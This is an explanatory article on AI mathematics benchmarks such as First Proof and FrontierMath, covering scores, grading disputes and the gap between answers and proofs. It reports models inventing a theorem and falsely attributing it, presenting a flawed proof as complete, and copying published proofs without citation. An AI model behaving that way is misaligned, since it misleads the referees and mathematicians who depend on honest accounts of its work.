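| First Proof, third round | Yes, but unpublished | A proof for referees to read | 7 of 10 |
| *OpenProblemBench* | No | A solution for evaluators to judge | 14% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No | A proof that a computer checks | 2 of 68 (3%) |

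The tests differ in budget and in the difficulty of their problems, so the table can't show how much each advantage contributes. But a model can clearly score 98% on one test of research-level mathematics and 3% on another.

### The parts of research that the tests leave out

In the paper for First Proof's first round, Abouzaid and colleagues divide mathematical research into three parts: choosing questions, developing new theories and definitions, and finding and proving answers. First Proof tests only the last, which they call the most well-specified and measurable. They illustrate the other parts with the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman was able to prove it only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics.

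Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what a crucial lemma should say is often much harder than proving it. First Proof questions usually supply the statement of such a lemma and ask only for the proof.

### Can a model get the answer without the argument?

Critics argued in 2025 that a model can succeed on FrontierMath without proving anything, because the benchmark requires only a short final answer.

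For example, a classic puzzle is to count the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points marked on it and no three lines cross at the same spot. For one to seven points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 and 57. A model could count these cases, find a fourth-degree polynomial that fits all seven, and use it to calculate the answer for 100 points, which is 3,926,176. A blind guess would not produce that number, so it passes FrontierMath's rule against guessable answers. Yet the model would have no explanation for why the polynomial is right.

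One reply is that spotting such patterns is part of research, since mathematicians usually guess a result before they prove it. Another is that harder problems have few small cases that are easy to calculate, so a model may need most of the real argument to make progress. Both replies have some merit. The person who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved found Astra's solution close to his own, but the first three Tier 4 solutions relied on assumptions that the models had not justified.

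Abouzaid and colleagues point out that short answers also suit reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct results. Developers can therefore train models on many such questions, and scores may rise faster than the ability to do research that no program can mark.

### First Proof's informal first round

The first round began on 6 February 2026, when eleven mathematicians published ten questions and encrypted answers. They released the answers a week later. Before publishing, they had tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI, giving each model one attempt. They tested more than ten questions to explore the boundary between what the models could and couldn't solve.

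Anyone could enter with any system, and the organisers did not grade the results. The Sociable reported that in the organisers' own tests, public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI used unreleased models alongside human mathematicians and proposed six solutions. Other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them.

According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work an AI had done without a mathematician's guidance. So they decided to run the next tests themselves and pay experts to grade the results.

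### The second round: 39 solutions and 30 referees

For the second round, in June 2026, mathematicians contributed ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Each system received all ten at once and had 24 hours to return solutions without human help. Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only publicly available models and harnesses built on them.

Two or three referees gave each anonymous solution one of four grades:

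- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** a specialist could fix the errors so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy might work, but repairing it would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as a pass. A correct proof got at least "minor revisions", even if the system had written it badly or cited its sources poorly.

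| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved that problem essentially flawlessly on its own, so the organisers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have done the same. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" because some solutions were on the edge of the pass mark, not because of Problem 6.

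Timeouts or similar faults also corrupted parts of Momus's run, according to its developers, so its one pass may understate what it can do.

### What the referees found

The systems tended to prove routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hard ones. On Problem 4, about how maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch surfaces, ChatGPT invented a theorem essentially equivalent to the result it had to prove, falsely attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the result from it in a few lines.

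Other errors were harder to see. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium, which it does. ChatGPT presented its proof as complete, but cited a known result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of probability zero). Handling the exceptions was the whole difficulty of the problem, and the organisers noted that a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a new argument that gave a slightly stronger result than the human proof at the corresponding step.

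A benchmark that scored only the short answer, "yes" or "no", would have given ChatGPT full credit on Problem 5. On Problem 8, where the answer is also "yes", three of the four systems appear to have argued for the right answer, but none had an acceptable proof. On Problem 7, by contrast, all four systems gave the right answer and proved it. FrontierMath's answers are much harder to guess than "yes" or "no", so it should give unearned credit less often, but a correct answer there can still come from reasoning with the same kinds of mistake.

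Some correct proofs relied on published work without citing it. Richard Schwartz, who wrote Problem 2, had already published a proof answering a similar question about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting that proof. Two of them never cited his paper, and one followed parts of it line by line, down to the labels in his diagrams. The organisers wrote that they would have flagged such work from a person as plagiarism.

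According to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s report, First Proof's Lauren Williams thought the unsolved problems were further from anything in the published literature, but not necessarily harder. If so, the systems' success depended heavily on how close a problem was to existing work, which people can't easily judge when they write the problem.

### Where the referees disagreed

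Human grading involves more judgment than grading by script. One referee rated ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, but the solution passed either way. On Problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution deserved major revisions or rejection because it left a step unproved. They thought the step was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it.

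Whether a problem counts as solved can depend on the referees' judgment, as it did for Problem 3. The task was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality always holds. The human authors had proved it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that result, but it proved the inequality for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that appeared to be new. It also found counterexamples for almost every *p* above 1/3. All three referees passed ProofCouncil's solution, although neither it nor the human solution answers the question completely.

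### What ten problems can say about a ranking

ProofCouncil passed Problems 3 and 5, which ChatGPT did not, and ChatGPT passed Problem 6, which ProofCouncil did not. By the sign test, this 2–1 split is no evidence that ProofCouncil was better. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT passed the same five problems, but UCLA's harness cost $4,799 and ChatGPT cost $117.

Even ProofCouncil's lead over Momus, six passes to one, has a *p*-value of 0.063. If OpenAI's servers had worked and ProofCouncil had passed Problem 6, the problems that only one of them passed would have split 6–0, giving a *p*-value of 0.031 and the only statistically significant difference in the round.

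The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the scale ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. A system that submitted nothing scored zero, which could be higher than its score for a wrong proof.

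| System | Main model | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

ProofCouncil's and Astra's leads over Humanize are statistically significant (*p* = 0.004 and 0.016), but Astra's leads over MerLean and Siege are not. MerLean solved fewer problems than the model it was built on, which suggests that a harness doesn't always help, though this difference could also be due to chance. Siege declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. A mathematician who has to check every proof might prefer it to a system that solves four problems and submits wrong proofs for the other six.

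### Setting problems that nobody has solved

First Proof needs new problems and about 30 referees for every round. Tests made of unsolved problems avoid part of this work because they have no answer key to write or protect. They also test more directly what people want to know, which is whether AI can discover something new.

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Open Problems as a pilot in January 2026, and it had 50 problems by the end of July. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board sorts them into four levels of importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each problem comes with a *verifier*, a program that checks a proposed solution. This method works only for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

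A Hadamard matrix of order 668, for example, is much harder to find than to check. It is a square grid with 668 rows and columns, in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill one in. In August 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

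Most research mathematics doesn't fit this format, because a proof that something is always true, or never happens, gives a verifier no object to inspect. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this limitation by requiring proofs in Lean. Bloom chose its problems from 652 that were still open on his website about questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He looked for problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A program checks that the model has proved or disproved exactly the stated conjecture, using only Lean's standard axioms.

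Problem 1 shows what success on such a test can mean. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, some large set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

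That proof is not part of Astra's 3% score, because it cost $405 and the limit was $300. In further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings, Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra could solve five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

- It solved Problems 74 and 126, the two in its official score, in all ten attempts.
- It solved Problems 1, 548 and 571 in four of ten attempts between them.
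- It solved none of another 56 conjectures in 172 attempts.

The official score is low but not due to luck. Astra reliably solves two of these problems, sometimes solves three more, and makes no progress on nearly all the rest. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

### Unsolved does not mean hard

Nobody can be sure how difficult an unsolved problem is, because it may have defeated specialists for decades or nobody may have tried very hard to solve it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. Each conjecture got up to three attempts, with a stronger model each time.

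The models produced candidate solutions to 62% of the conjectures: 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. When the researchers asked the same models to check the results, 84% passed, but no human expert has verified them. A typical attempt cost between 40 cents and two dollars.

Many of these solutions were minor. Of the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed the check, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning that they were on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was very likely meant to exclude. The third attempt produced more substantial results. Success rates of 62% on random conjectures and 3% on Bloom's selection can therefore both be accurate, because "AI solved an open problem" can describe very different results.

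Organisers can misjudge importance as well. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that AI had solved a conjecture from 2019. The conjecture's author, Will Brian, had tried several times to prove it and expected a solution to be publishable. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark, having decided in hindsight that it was not notable enough. That may be right, but organisers are more likely to reconsider a problem once AI has solved it, so they may tend to remove problems AI has solved and keep those it hasn't.

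Epoch AI also guesses that between 10% and 40% of the Open Problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. A system's failures are therefore weak evidence that it lacks ability, and Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for this benchmark. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this problem because a model can also succeed by disproving a conjecture. But a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument depends on known results that nobody has yet translated into Lean.

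Each problem is also useful only until someone solves it. One question in FrontierMath Erdős is how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew that the answer was 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each possibility. Within weeks of the benchmark's launch, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, included a paper showing that five colours are not enough, which settles one of the 68 conjectures.

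Finally, it can be hard to say who solved a problem. Epoch AI at first credited humans with any solution that AI had not found on its own. After one problem was solved in August 2026, one of the solution's authors said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI's help.

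### Did the benchmarks foretell AI's mathematical results?

When Epoch AI launched Open Problems in January 2026, it wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. It cited AI's rapid progress from struggling with high-school mathematics in mid-2024 to solving problems designed for top experts by the end of 2025.

The forecast was right. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled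 the three-dimensional case only in 2025. djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

In mathematics, at least, models that did well on questions with known answers were followed within months by models that proved things nobody knew. These results answer an objection that a sceptic could have raised in 2025, that high FrontierMath scores showed only an ability to reach answers people already had.

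But the scores were little help in predicting when this would happen or on what scale. In September 2026, a forecaster could have looked at Astra's 98% on Tier 4, which left little room for further gains, or its 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, which suggested that important open problems were still mostly out of reach. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, produced by an unreleased model that no public benchmark had measured.

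AI had already solved several minor Erdős problems by January, which also supported Epoch AI's forecast. Mathematics is only one case, and we don't know how often scores in other fields might rise in the same way without discoveries following.

Lists of successes need the same care as benchmark scores because they usually leave out the failures. The October release is unusual because its success rate is available. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and presented results on 372 (9%). OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. Of the 372 results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

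When the problems matter in themselves, the number solved is more important than the percentage. Leech and colleagues think the release may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics, even though a rate of 6% is low for a benchmark score.

### Is a gap opening between checkable and open-ended work?

Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). If they are right, high scores on automatically marked benchmarks are becoming a weaker guide to how well AI can do the rest of research.

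First Proof offers a small test of whether correct solutions are also well explained, since its referees judge exposition as well as correctness. It reports that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions in October had negative average scores for exposition, though nearly all of them were correct.

It is less clear that the gap between correctness and attribution is growing. OpenAI's entry went from five correct solutions in June to seven in October. Referees flagged citation problems in eight of its ten solutions in June, and judged four of the ten to have adequate citations in October. Correctness and attribution therefore improved by about the same amount, though the standards were not identical and changes this small could be due to chance.

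No scores exist for choosing questions or building theories. The First Proof organisers say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. It hopes some of its Open Problems will require new theory, but expects to find out which ones only when mathematicians study the solutions.
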